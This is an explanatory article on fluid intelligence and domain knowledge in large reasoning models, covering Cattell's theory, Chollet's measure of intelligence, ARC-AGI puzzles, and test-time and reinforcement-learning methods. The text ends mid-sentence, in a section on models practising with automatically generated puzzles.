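# Fluid intelligence and domain knowledge in large reasoning models: how far they adapt to unfamiliar tasks

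## What do fluid intelligence and domain knowledge mean?

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems when stored knowledge and practised methods are not enough. Psychologists contrast it with crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person gains through learning and experience. Both terms come from research on human mental tests in the 1940s. AI researchers have since borrowed them to ask how much a program relies on similar problems in its training when it solves a hard problem.

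Large reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says these models can adapt to some tasks unlike their training data, but only with extensive domain knowledge, meaning the facts, concepts and solution methods particular to a field. The foundation, which publishes puzzle tests for AI, finds this strange because "Human reasoning capability is not bound by domain knowledge". It cites the models' limited ability to adapt to new domains as a key argument that they fall short of general intelligence. The paper also introduced a set of small wordless games. People can solve all of them, but the best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

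### Two kinds of ability in people

The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the distinction in 1943, in a paper on how to test the intelligence of adults. Brown (2016) quotes his definitions in *Hebb and Cattell*. Fluid ability is "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments", where fundaments are the things compared. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability originally formed these habits, but they no longer require new insight.

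John Horn, a student of Cattell's who developed the theory further, illustrated the difference with a riddle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can write x for the number of one-legged patients, count two shoes each for half of the other 100 − x, and get x + (100 − x) = 100. A child who has never learned algebra may notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, so the answer must be 100. We can't tell from the answer alone which method a person used, and the same is true whenever a model gets a puzzle right.

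The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb described two very similar factors before Cattell's paper appeared, and Brown argues from the two men's letters that the theory was essentially Hebb's. Some of the early evidence came from brain injury. After a surgeon removed his right temporal lobe, one of Hebb's patients scored well above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block designs. Hebb distinguished the capacity to develop new patterns of response from the use of patterns already developed. He denied that this was a distinction between intelligence and knowledge, and he considered a stock of solutions and ways of seeing things an important part of what people mean by intelligence in an adult.

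The two abilities also change differently with age. Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018) report in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence* that both rise through childhood, but from young adulthood fluid ability declines while crystallized ability holds steady or grows. The main objection they note is that fluid ability is hard to distinguish in practice from general intelligence, the common factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. No test isolates fluid ability cleanly either, and Cattell himself held that intelligence tests measure the combined result of both abilities at every age.

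Cattell also proposed that people invest fluid ability in acquiring knowledge. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* (Ganzach, 2021) quotes the idea that a pupil's crystallized ability this year depends on last year's fluid ability and last year's interest in school work. Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living coral once grew.

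The evidence for investment is mixed. Ganzach analysed test scores from more than 11,000 young Americans and asked whether fluid ability mattered more among people who were more likely to take an interest in a subject. It did in 14 of 24 comparisons, and the other ten showed no significant effect. However, Ganzach had no pure measure of fluid ability and used tests of speed instead. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, and found that fluid ability at the start did not significantly predict the change in crystallized ability. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* sets out a rival account, in which the abilities help each other grow.

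Even if Cattell was right that people's knowledge reflects their fluid intelligence, the same inference does not hold for language models. An adult's wide vocabulary is some evidence of the fluid ability used to acquire it. A language model gets its vocabulary from text that people wrote, so its extensive knowledge is much weaker evidence that it could have worked any of it out.

### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

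In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) proposed a definition meant to cover people and machines alike. Skill, on this view, is how well a system performs a task, and it is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can buy it. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, or they can give it vastly more practice than any person gets. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

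I = average over tasks of [ w × S × G / (P + E) ]

- I is the intelligence of the system over some chosen range of tasks.
- w is the weight, or value, that the assessor places on a task.
- S is the level of skill that the system reaches on it.
- G is generalization difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the training. Chollet takes the shortest program that handles the training cases and asks what share of the full solution is still missing. If G is 0, whatever fits the training cases also passes the test.
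- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system holds before it starts on the task.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system takes in while learning the task, on the same scale. Data that repeats what the system already has adds nothing.

The full version also averages over the different courses of training that could bring a system to the required skill. The simplified one is enough to compare two imaginary systems on a single task with a weight of 1:

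| | S | G | P | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| System B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same test score, but on Chollet's measure A is four times as intelligent because it reached the same skill with a seventh of the experience. The gap may well be larger. If B's extra practice included cases close to those in the test, the test was less unfamiliar to B. Lowering B's G to 0.1 to reflect this would reduce its result to 0.1, a twentieth of A's.

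When a language model meets a new puzzle, everything relevant in the enormous body of text it was trained on counts as P in the formula. Relying on knowledge therefore lowers the result by definition, so anyone who accepts the formula has already accepted part of the case against language models. The formula can guide the design of a test, but nobody can directly compute I for a real model, because Chollet measures G, P and E by the lengths of shortest programs, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job.

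*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, as Chollet's definition has it, but concedes that such efficiency is hard to deny as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet's concept also differs in kind from Cattell's fluid ability, which is a dimension along which people differ and which psychologists infer from patterns in many people's scores. Chollet's concept can in principle be applied to a single system without comparing it to others.

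### New to the system, or new to its developers as well

A task can be new to a system alone, or to both the system and its developers. If a program has learned to tell cats from dogs, a fresh photograph of a cat is new to the program, but its developers expected such photographs and prepared it for them. Chollet calls success here system-centric generalization. Developer-aware generalization is success on a task that neither the system nor its developers had encountered. Chollet wanted tests to require developer-aware generalization, because otherwise they may measure the developers' foresight.

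Chollet also graded generalization by breadth. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalize, because it faces no uncertainty. The cat-and-dog program generalizes locally, to new cases of one known task. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalize broadly, to a wide range of related situations that its makers could not list in advance. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's examples are living creatures, above all humans.

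The scheme assumes that developers know at least as much as their system has encountered, but training on web text complicates this. A company may train a model on so much text that no employee could read more than a small fraction of it. A type of puzzle could then be new to everyone at the company even though the training data includes a worked solution from a hobbyist's web page.

### A puzzle worked by hand

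Chollet published a set of puzzles with the 2019 paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of input and output grids, then a test input for which the solver must construct the output. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report a median of three example pairs and allow two attempts per test input; the 2019 rules allowed three. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, according to the notes to the public data set, *ARC AGI 2*, and every cell holds a digit from 0 to 9. People usually see the digits displayed as ten colours, but the files are plain lists of numbers, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* explains.

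Each puzzle follows a rule of its own. Here is a made-up one, far smaller than most, in which 0 is the empty background:

```
             input      output

Example 1    0 3 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 3 0

Example 2    0 0 0      0 0 0
             7 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      7 0 0

Example 3    4 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      4 0 0
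             5 0 0      5 0 0

Test         0 2 0      ? ? ?
             0 0 6      ? ? ?
             0 8 0      ? ? ?
```

In Example 1, the 3 may have moved down two rows, the whole grid may have turned upside down, or the 3 may have fallen until something stopped it. Example 2 rules out the first two, because the 7 moves only one row, and turning the grid upside down would have left it in the middle row. That leaves falling, and Example 3 shows that the 4 stops on top of the 5 instead of replacing it. In the test, the 2 therefore drops one row and lands on the 8, while the 6 drops to the bottom row. The answer, row by row, is 0 0 0; 0 2 0; 0 8 6.

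Every step of the solution uses very basic knowledge. Saying that the 3 "moved" assumes that it is one lasting object, although the digits are equally consistent with one 3 vanishing and another appearing. "Fell" and "came to rest on" draw on elementary physics, and "down" and "floor" draw on geometry. Chollet calls such notions Core Knowledge priors, after the work of developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, and lists four groups: objects and their elementary physics, agents that pursue goals, small numbers with simple arithmetic, and basic geometry and topology (such as inside and outside). Chollet and colleagues say that all humans share these priors and that children typically acquire them before age four.

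The puzzles are designed to require only these priors. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a test in written English would disadvantage people who do not know English and machines without extensive training on text. Limiting P to what every solver can reasonably have is meant to make scores comparable between people and machines.

A solver with no concept of gravity could still pass by following the instruction "in each column, put the zeros on top and keep the other digits in order", which gives the right answer in all four cases. Few people would think of this rule first, but a program that receives digits might. Practice would help either kind of solver. Someone who had already done fifty puzzles about falling blocks would try gravity at once, and would need far less of the ability the puzzle was meant to measure.

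### What counts as unfamiliar to a model

A base language model is trained to predict text and answers directly, without extended reasoning first. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although people need only about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle. It says large reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, were the first to show fluid intelligence above zero. Models vary enormously in how much they write before answering. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Chollet and colleagues counted 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one) from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 from Gemini 3 Deep Think.

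The training distribution is the range of data and tasks on which developers trained a model, and a task outside that range is out of distribution. In practice, tasks differ from the training data by degrees. Suppose a model's training data contained the falling-digits puzzle. The same puzzle with other digits is hardly new. A version in which everything slides to the left is a little newer, and one in which digits fall and then change colour on contact is newer again. A puzzle whose rule resembles nothing in the data is further still from what the model was trained on. Domain knowledge also varies by degrees, and ARC Prize Foundation uses the term "knowledge coverage" for how fully the training data represents a task's domain.

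Anyone who cannot inspect a model's training data has to guess how familiar a task is to the model, and the guess can be wrong even when the puzzles are secret. When ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the code that links digits to colours. Yet the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3)" and correctly paired magenta with 6. The foundation concludes that ARC-AGI data is well represented in the model's training. That is a fair conclusion about the format, but the colour code is public, so the model's use of it is not evidence that it had seen the particular puzzles it was given. It also leaves open how much of the solving was new.

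Test designers can measure how much their own tasks differ from one another. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too alike. The same comparison between a game and a model's training data would show how new the game was to the model, but designers would need access to that data.

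## How can a trained model adapt to a task it has not seen?

Training sets the numbers inside a language model, called weights or parameters, and developers normally leave them fixed afterwards. A model that solves the falling-digits puzzle has the same weights before and after, so it is not obvious how it could learn the rule. Test-time adaptation is any change in a system's behaviour or weights while it works on one new task. Most test-time adaptation leaves the weights unchanged and relies on the text available to the model, sometimes with software that tests the model's answers. Some systems retrain the weights separately for each puzzle.

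### Learning from examples in the context

A model's weights determine how it processes text, but its output also depends on the text itself. For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from that token and the ones before it. If the prompt contains three solved examples of falling digits, they change the activations the model computes for the test grid, and so change its answer. With different examples, the same weights can produce mirror images instead. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the examples are in the context, so a new conversation has to include them again.

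Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, tested whether examples in the prompt only help a model recognise a task it practised in training. They trained small models from scratch on tasks that each had a hidden list of numbers, w. The model saw pairs of x and y, where y was w · x plus some noise, and had to predict y for a new x. Models trained on few different values of w treated each new problem as one they had met before. Once the variety of training tasks passed a threshold, models handled new values of w about as well as the best statistical method. In-context learning can therefore work on tasks that were absent from training. However, every task belonged to one family, linear prediction, which the models had practised heavily.

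### Writing out a chain of reasoning

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if it answers at once, it has to infer the task's rule and apply it within that limit. A large reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and later steps can use what it has already written. Chollet and colleagues interpret this chain of reasoning as a natural-language program that the model composes for each task, without changing its weights.

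The chain can also contain guesses and tests. In one example that Chollet and colleagues quote, the open model QwQ 32B writes that the output may repeat each input row three times, then breaks off with "Wait" at the third output row. The slides *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* show a model testing its guesses with code. Its first program fails to reproduce the first example, so the model writes that the rule may involve gravity and generates another program, which passes.

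Longer reasoning can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, cite ARC Prize Foundation's measurements of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. The model solved 22.8% of hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 42.4% at its extra-high setting. In their own competition runs, Nguyen and Trinh found that a model was rarely right when it hit its token limit and had to answer immediately.

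### Refinement loops around the model

A model that checks its own guess uses the same weights for both, so it can repeat its mistake. A refinement loop can hand the checking to ordinary software. Grid puzzles suit this well, because the example pairs provide an exact test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a loop from the company Poetiq:

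1. The model writes code to solve the puzzle.
2. The system runs the code and checks the result.
3. If there are errors, the system has them fixed and tries again.
4. The system combines several independent runs into a final answer.

Chollet and colleagues verified that this loop raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Other loops refine different things. Jeremy Berman's entry to the 2025 competition evolved solutions written in plain language, while E. Pang's evolved Python programs and built a library of reusable functions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a program that represents the game's rules.

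A program can fit every example and still be wrong. In the falling-digits puzzle, the rule "move any 4 to the middle row and every other digit to the bottom row" fits all three examples, but in the test it sends the 2 and the 8 to the same cell. The simpler rule about falling fits the examples too, so to favour it, these systems rely mostly on what the model learned in training about which rules are plausible.

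The model also has to propose the right rule, because checking can reject many bad candidates without producing a good one. This is presumably why Chollet and colleagues say that a refinement loop still requires a model with adequate knowledge of the domain.

### Changing the weights for one puzzle

Test-time training continues a model's training on the puzzle it has to solve. A puzzle comes with only about three solved examples, so developers make variants of it. If they hide the output of Example 3 in the falling-digits puzzle, Examples 1 and 2 become the demonstrations for a practice puzzle with a known answer. They can do this with each of the three examples. Rotating and reflecting all the grids together gives eight versions, in some of which the digits rise or slide sideways. There are also 3,024 ways to replace the four digits in the examples with four distinct digits from 1 to 9.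 That makes 3 × 8 × 3,024 = 72,576 practice puzzles.

In test-time training, a system trains on altered copies of a puzzle's worked examples, such as rotated or recoloured ones. It then answers the real test input and returns to its original weights for the next puzzle. Many systems train only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation. Rotations and colour swaps also help a system choose an answer. In 2024, a system by a team called the ARChitects scored 53.5% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It generated several candidate answers and preferred those to which its model gave a high probability across several rotated or recoloured versions of the puzzle.

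The gains from test-time training can be very large for small models. *arc tiny transformer models*, a public collection of model weights, includes a 50-million-parameter network that solves 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles when it gives only its most likely answer. With test-time training and 128 candidate answers from altered versions of each puzzle, it solves 47.75%. The second figure also allows two attempts, so test-time training accounts for only part of the difference.

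### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning rewards a base language model for correct results instead of for predicting text. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of attempts at a problem, and a program checks each final answer and assigns a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

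A = (r − average r in the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model doesn't have to be shown how to reason, because attempts in which it breaks a problem into steps and catches its own errors succeed more often and so become more common. DeepSeek trained a base model this way without any worked solutions, and its score on the American mathematics contest AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

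The formula also suggests why this training might tie reasoning to particular domains. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a one in a thousand chance of success per attempt, a group of eight contains a right answer only 0.8% of the time. The base model therefore has to know enough about a domain to succeed now and then. The training also needs an automatic way to check answers. Mathematics and programming meet both requirements, but no program can judge career advice or an interpretation of a poem as reliably.

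Some habits learned in these domains, such as checking a rule against every example, are useful almost anywhere and ought to carry over to other domains. Others, such as proof by induction, are useful mainly in mathematics. We can't tell from the training method alone how much of a model's reasoning is general.

### The two-conditions claim

ARC Prize (2025) turned this connection into a claim about what AI can automate. Its analysis of that year's competition calls a domain "reliably automatable", with no new science needed, if the underlying model has sufficient knowledge coverage and the task provides a verifiable feedback signal. It cites as evidence progress on ARC-AGI-2, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at the 2025 ICPC programming contest.

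As worded, the claim is that the two conditions together are enough, not that a model must fail when one is missing. ARC Prize comes close to the stronger claim when it describes reasoning performance as "tied to model knowledge". All three pieces of evidence come from domains that arguably meet both conditions, so they cannot show what happens in domains that don't. A fair test would need a domain with an excellent checker and hardly any coverage.

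Outsiders can only guess at a commercial model's training coverage, so the reasoning can become circular. If we infer good coverage whenever a model succeeds and poor coverage whenever it fails, no result could count against the claim. Researchers can test the claim only if they estimate coverage before they see the score, for instance by searching an open model's training data or by inventing a domain themselves.

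### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, then the base model's training sets a ceiling on what a reasoning model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

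pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model might solve problems A and B 2% of the time each. After training, it might solve A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. A base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked reasoning did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

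In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that a base model given hundreds of attempts can get a short numerical answer right through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct, trained models stayed ahead of base models on mathematics problems at every number of attempts. This weakens the result more for mathematics than for programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a set of tests.

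Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped training too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded even though the base model had failed every attempt. The largest gains came where the base model had been weakest, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if training only improved existing strengths.

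The cleanest evidence comes from *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used invented functions that alter strings of letters and have meaningless names. The researchers first taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, without showing the definitions. The model improved on longer combinations it had never practised, while ordinary training on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The skill of combining also carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations.

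That proviso suggests that reinforcement learning can add a real and fairly general ability to combine known parts in new ways, but that the result still depends on knowing the parts. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what it means to say a model "can" solve a problem. A base model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so in a sense it can already produce any solution. But a solution with a probability of one in a million takes about 700,000 attempts to reach a 50% chance of success. A training method that raises this probability to one in ten has, for practical purposes, created an ability.

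### What the competition systems knew beforehand

The ARC Prize competitions give a rough idea of how much prior knowledge a system needs to adapt. ARC Prize (2026) bans internet access during evaluation, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude, and requires winners to publish their code. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, a system has 12 hours on four graphics processors to solve 240 hidden puzzles. The table shows six systems from 2025 and 2026. Chollet and colleagues describe the 2025 systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) covers the 2026 agents, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the other two 2026 results.

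| System | Training before the test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | None | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | ARC puzzles only | 45% | 8% |
| NVARC (2025 winner) | General text, then 3.26 million puzzle samples | – | 24.03% |
| 76-million-parameter model (2026) | From scratch, data not reported | – | 35.69% |
| "No Silver Bullets" agents (2026) | Open reasoning model, adapted further | – | 87.22% |
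| Fields Model (2026 winner) | Not reported | – | 91.25% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences mean little.

CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts each puzzle with random weights. It trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description of it. A description's length is the information needed to specify the network's solution plus the information needed to correct its errors. A rule such as "digits fall" is much shorter than a list of every output cell, so a short description tends to capture the rule. CompressARC solved a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without any earlier training, but its designers had built in assumptions that suit the puzzles, such as that colours are interchangeable.

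The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state several times, revises the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Chollet and colleagues class it as a "zero-pretraining" method. It never trains on general text, but it does train on many ARC puzzles together. A developer's write-up, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, disputes the model's count of 7 million parameters, arguing that this count leaves out more than 100 million trained weights in the embeddings and that these make the model more like a lookup table.

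The small network in the same write-up, trained from scratch on ARC and similar puzzles, scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1. When the developer trained it on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. Training on other puzzles therefore more than doubled the score, without any general text. The network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

People can also write knowledge into a system by hand. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system with no neural network that searches for programs using hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge priors. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that the two systems solve partly different sets of puzzles.

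Two researchers at NVIDIA built NVARC, the 2025 winner, by training an open language model with 4 billion parameters on a huge number of puzzles, many of them artificial, and then training it again on each test puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys 82 approaches and takes the winners' need for hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples as confirmation that reasoning "remains knowledge-bound". Needing so much practice counts against these systems on Chollet's measure of intelligence. But this evidence comes from small models with little reasoning of their own, and it may not apply to larger ones.

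Training on more puzzles didn't always help, and their relevance seems to have mattered more than their number. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules and trained NVARC's released model further. Adding 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score on hidden tasks from 28.96% to 31.72%, and no version trained with the synthetic puzzles did better. The synthetic puzzles looked rather different from real ones. For instance, the output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

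In 2026 the leading scores were far higher. Frieder's agents ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open reasoning model with more than 100 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest hardware. Several agents wrote and tested programs independently, and another inspected their solutions and revised the answers. In the contest for ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and did not train on the test games. One submission in each contest also used weights trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to the combination of many design choices rather than to any single component.

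Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and improved the system's procedure for using its 12-hour time limit, with a program to check each answer. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, and most of the gain came from the improved procedure. The original model scores about the same as this without a time limit, so much of the work went into getting the existing ability out of the model within 12 hours.

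Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, which won with 91.25%, was one of four entries that scored above 85% on the hidden puzzles. Faisal doesn't report the training data for it or for the 76-million-parameter model, which makes the two most interesting results the hardest to interpret. If the small model saw only ARC's own puzzles, its score of 35.69% would be strong evidence that adaptation needs little stored knowledge. If it saw millions of synthetic puzzles, it would be closer to NVARC. The better documented systems show that a little adaptation is possible with almost no prior data, but the systems with high scores on ARC-AGI-2 had a great deal of it.

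### Do facts and reasoning use separate parts of a network?

Chollet and colleagues say AI still needs new ideas, including a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. Some evidence from inside networks suggests that the two are already partly separate. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) studies this using curvature, which measures how sharply a model's average prediction error rises after a small change to its weights in a given direction. The error rises steeply if the model uses that direction for many kinds of text, but hardly changes if the direction serves only to recall one memorised passage.

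The Goodfire team removed the low-curvature parts of a language model's weights. The model then recited only about 3% of the passages it had memorised, but it kept nearly all of its performance on logical reasoning tests. Performance dropped much more on arithmetic, to between 66% and 86% of its earlier level, and on recalling facts without a source text. Arithmetic in these models evidently relies on some of the same specialised weights as memorised facts.

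Work on the 2026 competition offers a second, weaker hint. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture-of-experts model whose layers each contain 512 small sub-networks called experts and send each token to a few of them. To save memory, Nguyen and Trinh kept only 296 experts per layer, choosing those that were active on ARC training puzzles or needed for writing programs. This version achieved their best score, 56.67%. A model can apparently lose over 40% of its experts and still solve many grid puzzles, but Nguyen and Trinh did not measure what other knowledge or skills it lost.

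Neither result separates reasoning from knowledge of a field's concepts and solution methods. Goodfire's method removes information useful for only a few texts, such as a memorised passage or an obscure fact. A field's concepts and solution methods, such as those for problems about falling objects, are useful across many texts, so the method would largely leave them intact, along with general reasoning.

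## Do models solve new grid puzzles by adapting or by having practised?

Between 2024 and 2026, the best commercial score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 5% to 98.5%. The models may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules, or their developers may have trained them on so many similar puzzles that few rules were still unfamiliar. Either could produce the same score, so researchers have also tested models on altered puzzles and examined the rules the models give for their answers.

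### How the scores rose

ARC Prize tests commercial models on "semi-private" sets of unpublished puzzles, 100 for ARC-AGI-1 and 120 for ARC-AGI-2. It has to send these puzzles to the companies' servers. The companies agree to keep no data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time. Each model gets a single run, without code execution or web search.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and four years of larger models raised the score only to 5%, with GPT-4o. ARC Prize then tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. It scored 75.7% when it sampled six answers per puzzle and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024 (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). The 2026 scores in the table are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

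| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | – | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | – | $4,560 |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 (ARC-AGI-2) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | – | 52.9% | $1.90 |
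| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |

OpenAI had not published a price for o3-preview, so estimates of its cost vary widely. *ARC AGI 2* gives $200 and $20,000 per puzzle for the two settings. The lower figures in the table come from ARC Prize's later recalculation at o3-pro's price. Even the cheaper setting cost more than the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. A year later, GPT-5.2 was cheaper than people on the harder test, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out. ARC Prize had paid its human testers $5 per puzzle, plus at least $115 for showing up.

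The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse than the preview. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released version was a different model with less computation available for each puzzle, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on ARC puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, where more of the rules have several interacting parts, the released o3 scored below 3%.

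By late 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on both tests. Ten models scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that the last puzzle or two may be faulty or ambiguous. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2 they guarantee only that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of two to ten who tried it, so "solvable by humans" does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. Some recent models still score much lower. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026.

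### Why ARC Prize saw the first fluid intelligence

In ARC Prize's report on o3, Chollet described a base language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. The model retrieves and applies the program that best fits the prompt, a process he called "memorize, fetch, apply". With enough training data, it can reach any level of skill at any task, but it fails when no stored program fits. Solving such a task requires combining pieces of existing knowledge into a new program. Chollet thought o3 did this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, though he said he was speculating about how OpenAI had built it.

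His main evidence was that from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, models gained a great deal of knowledge but barely improved on ARC-AGI-1, whereas with reasoning, the score rose by 70 points. If a lack of stored knowledge had been the obstacle, the larger base models should have made more progress.

The comparison was confounded because OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to test. The released o3 is a partial control because OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC, although its training data probably included web text containing the puzzles. By June 2025, ARC Prize listed it at 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1, at $0.50 per puzzle. That is still about twelve times GPT-4o's score, so direct training on the public puzzles is unlikely to explain most of the jump.

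However, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did little better than GPT-4o in one test. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, gave both models 50 public training puzzles. GPT-4o solved 16% and o1-preview 18%, a difference of one puzzle. GPT-4o's score is higher here than in ARC Prize's test partly because the public training puzzles are easier. Writing out long reasoning was evidently not enough by itself, and something in the training of later models must have made that reasoning more useful for grids.

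By March 2026 the public puzzles had been online for more than six years, yet base models still did poorly, so seeing the puzzles in web text does not enable a model to solve new ones without reasoning through them first. But this doesn't show that reasoning models adapt to new rules, because they also go through reinforcement learning, during which developers can have them practise on such puzzles.

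### Practice on millions of similar puzzles

ARC Prize Foundation itself proposed the rival explanation. Grid puzzles are a verifiable domain, so developers can produce practice material automatically:

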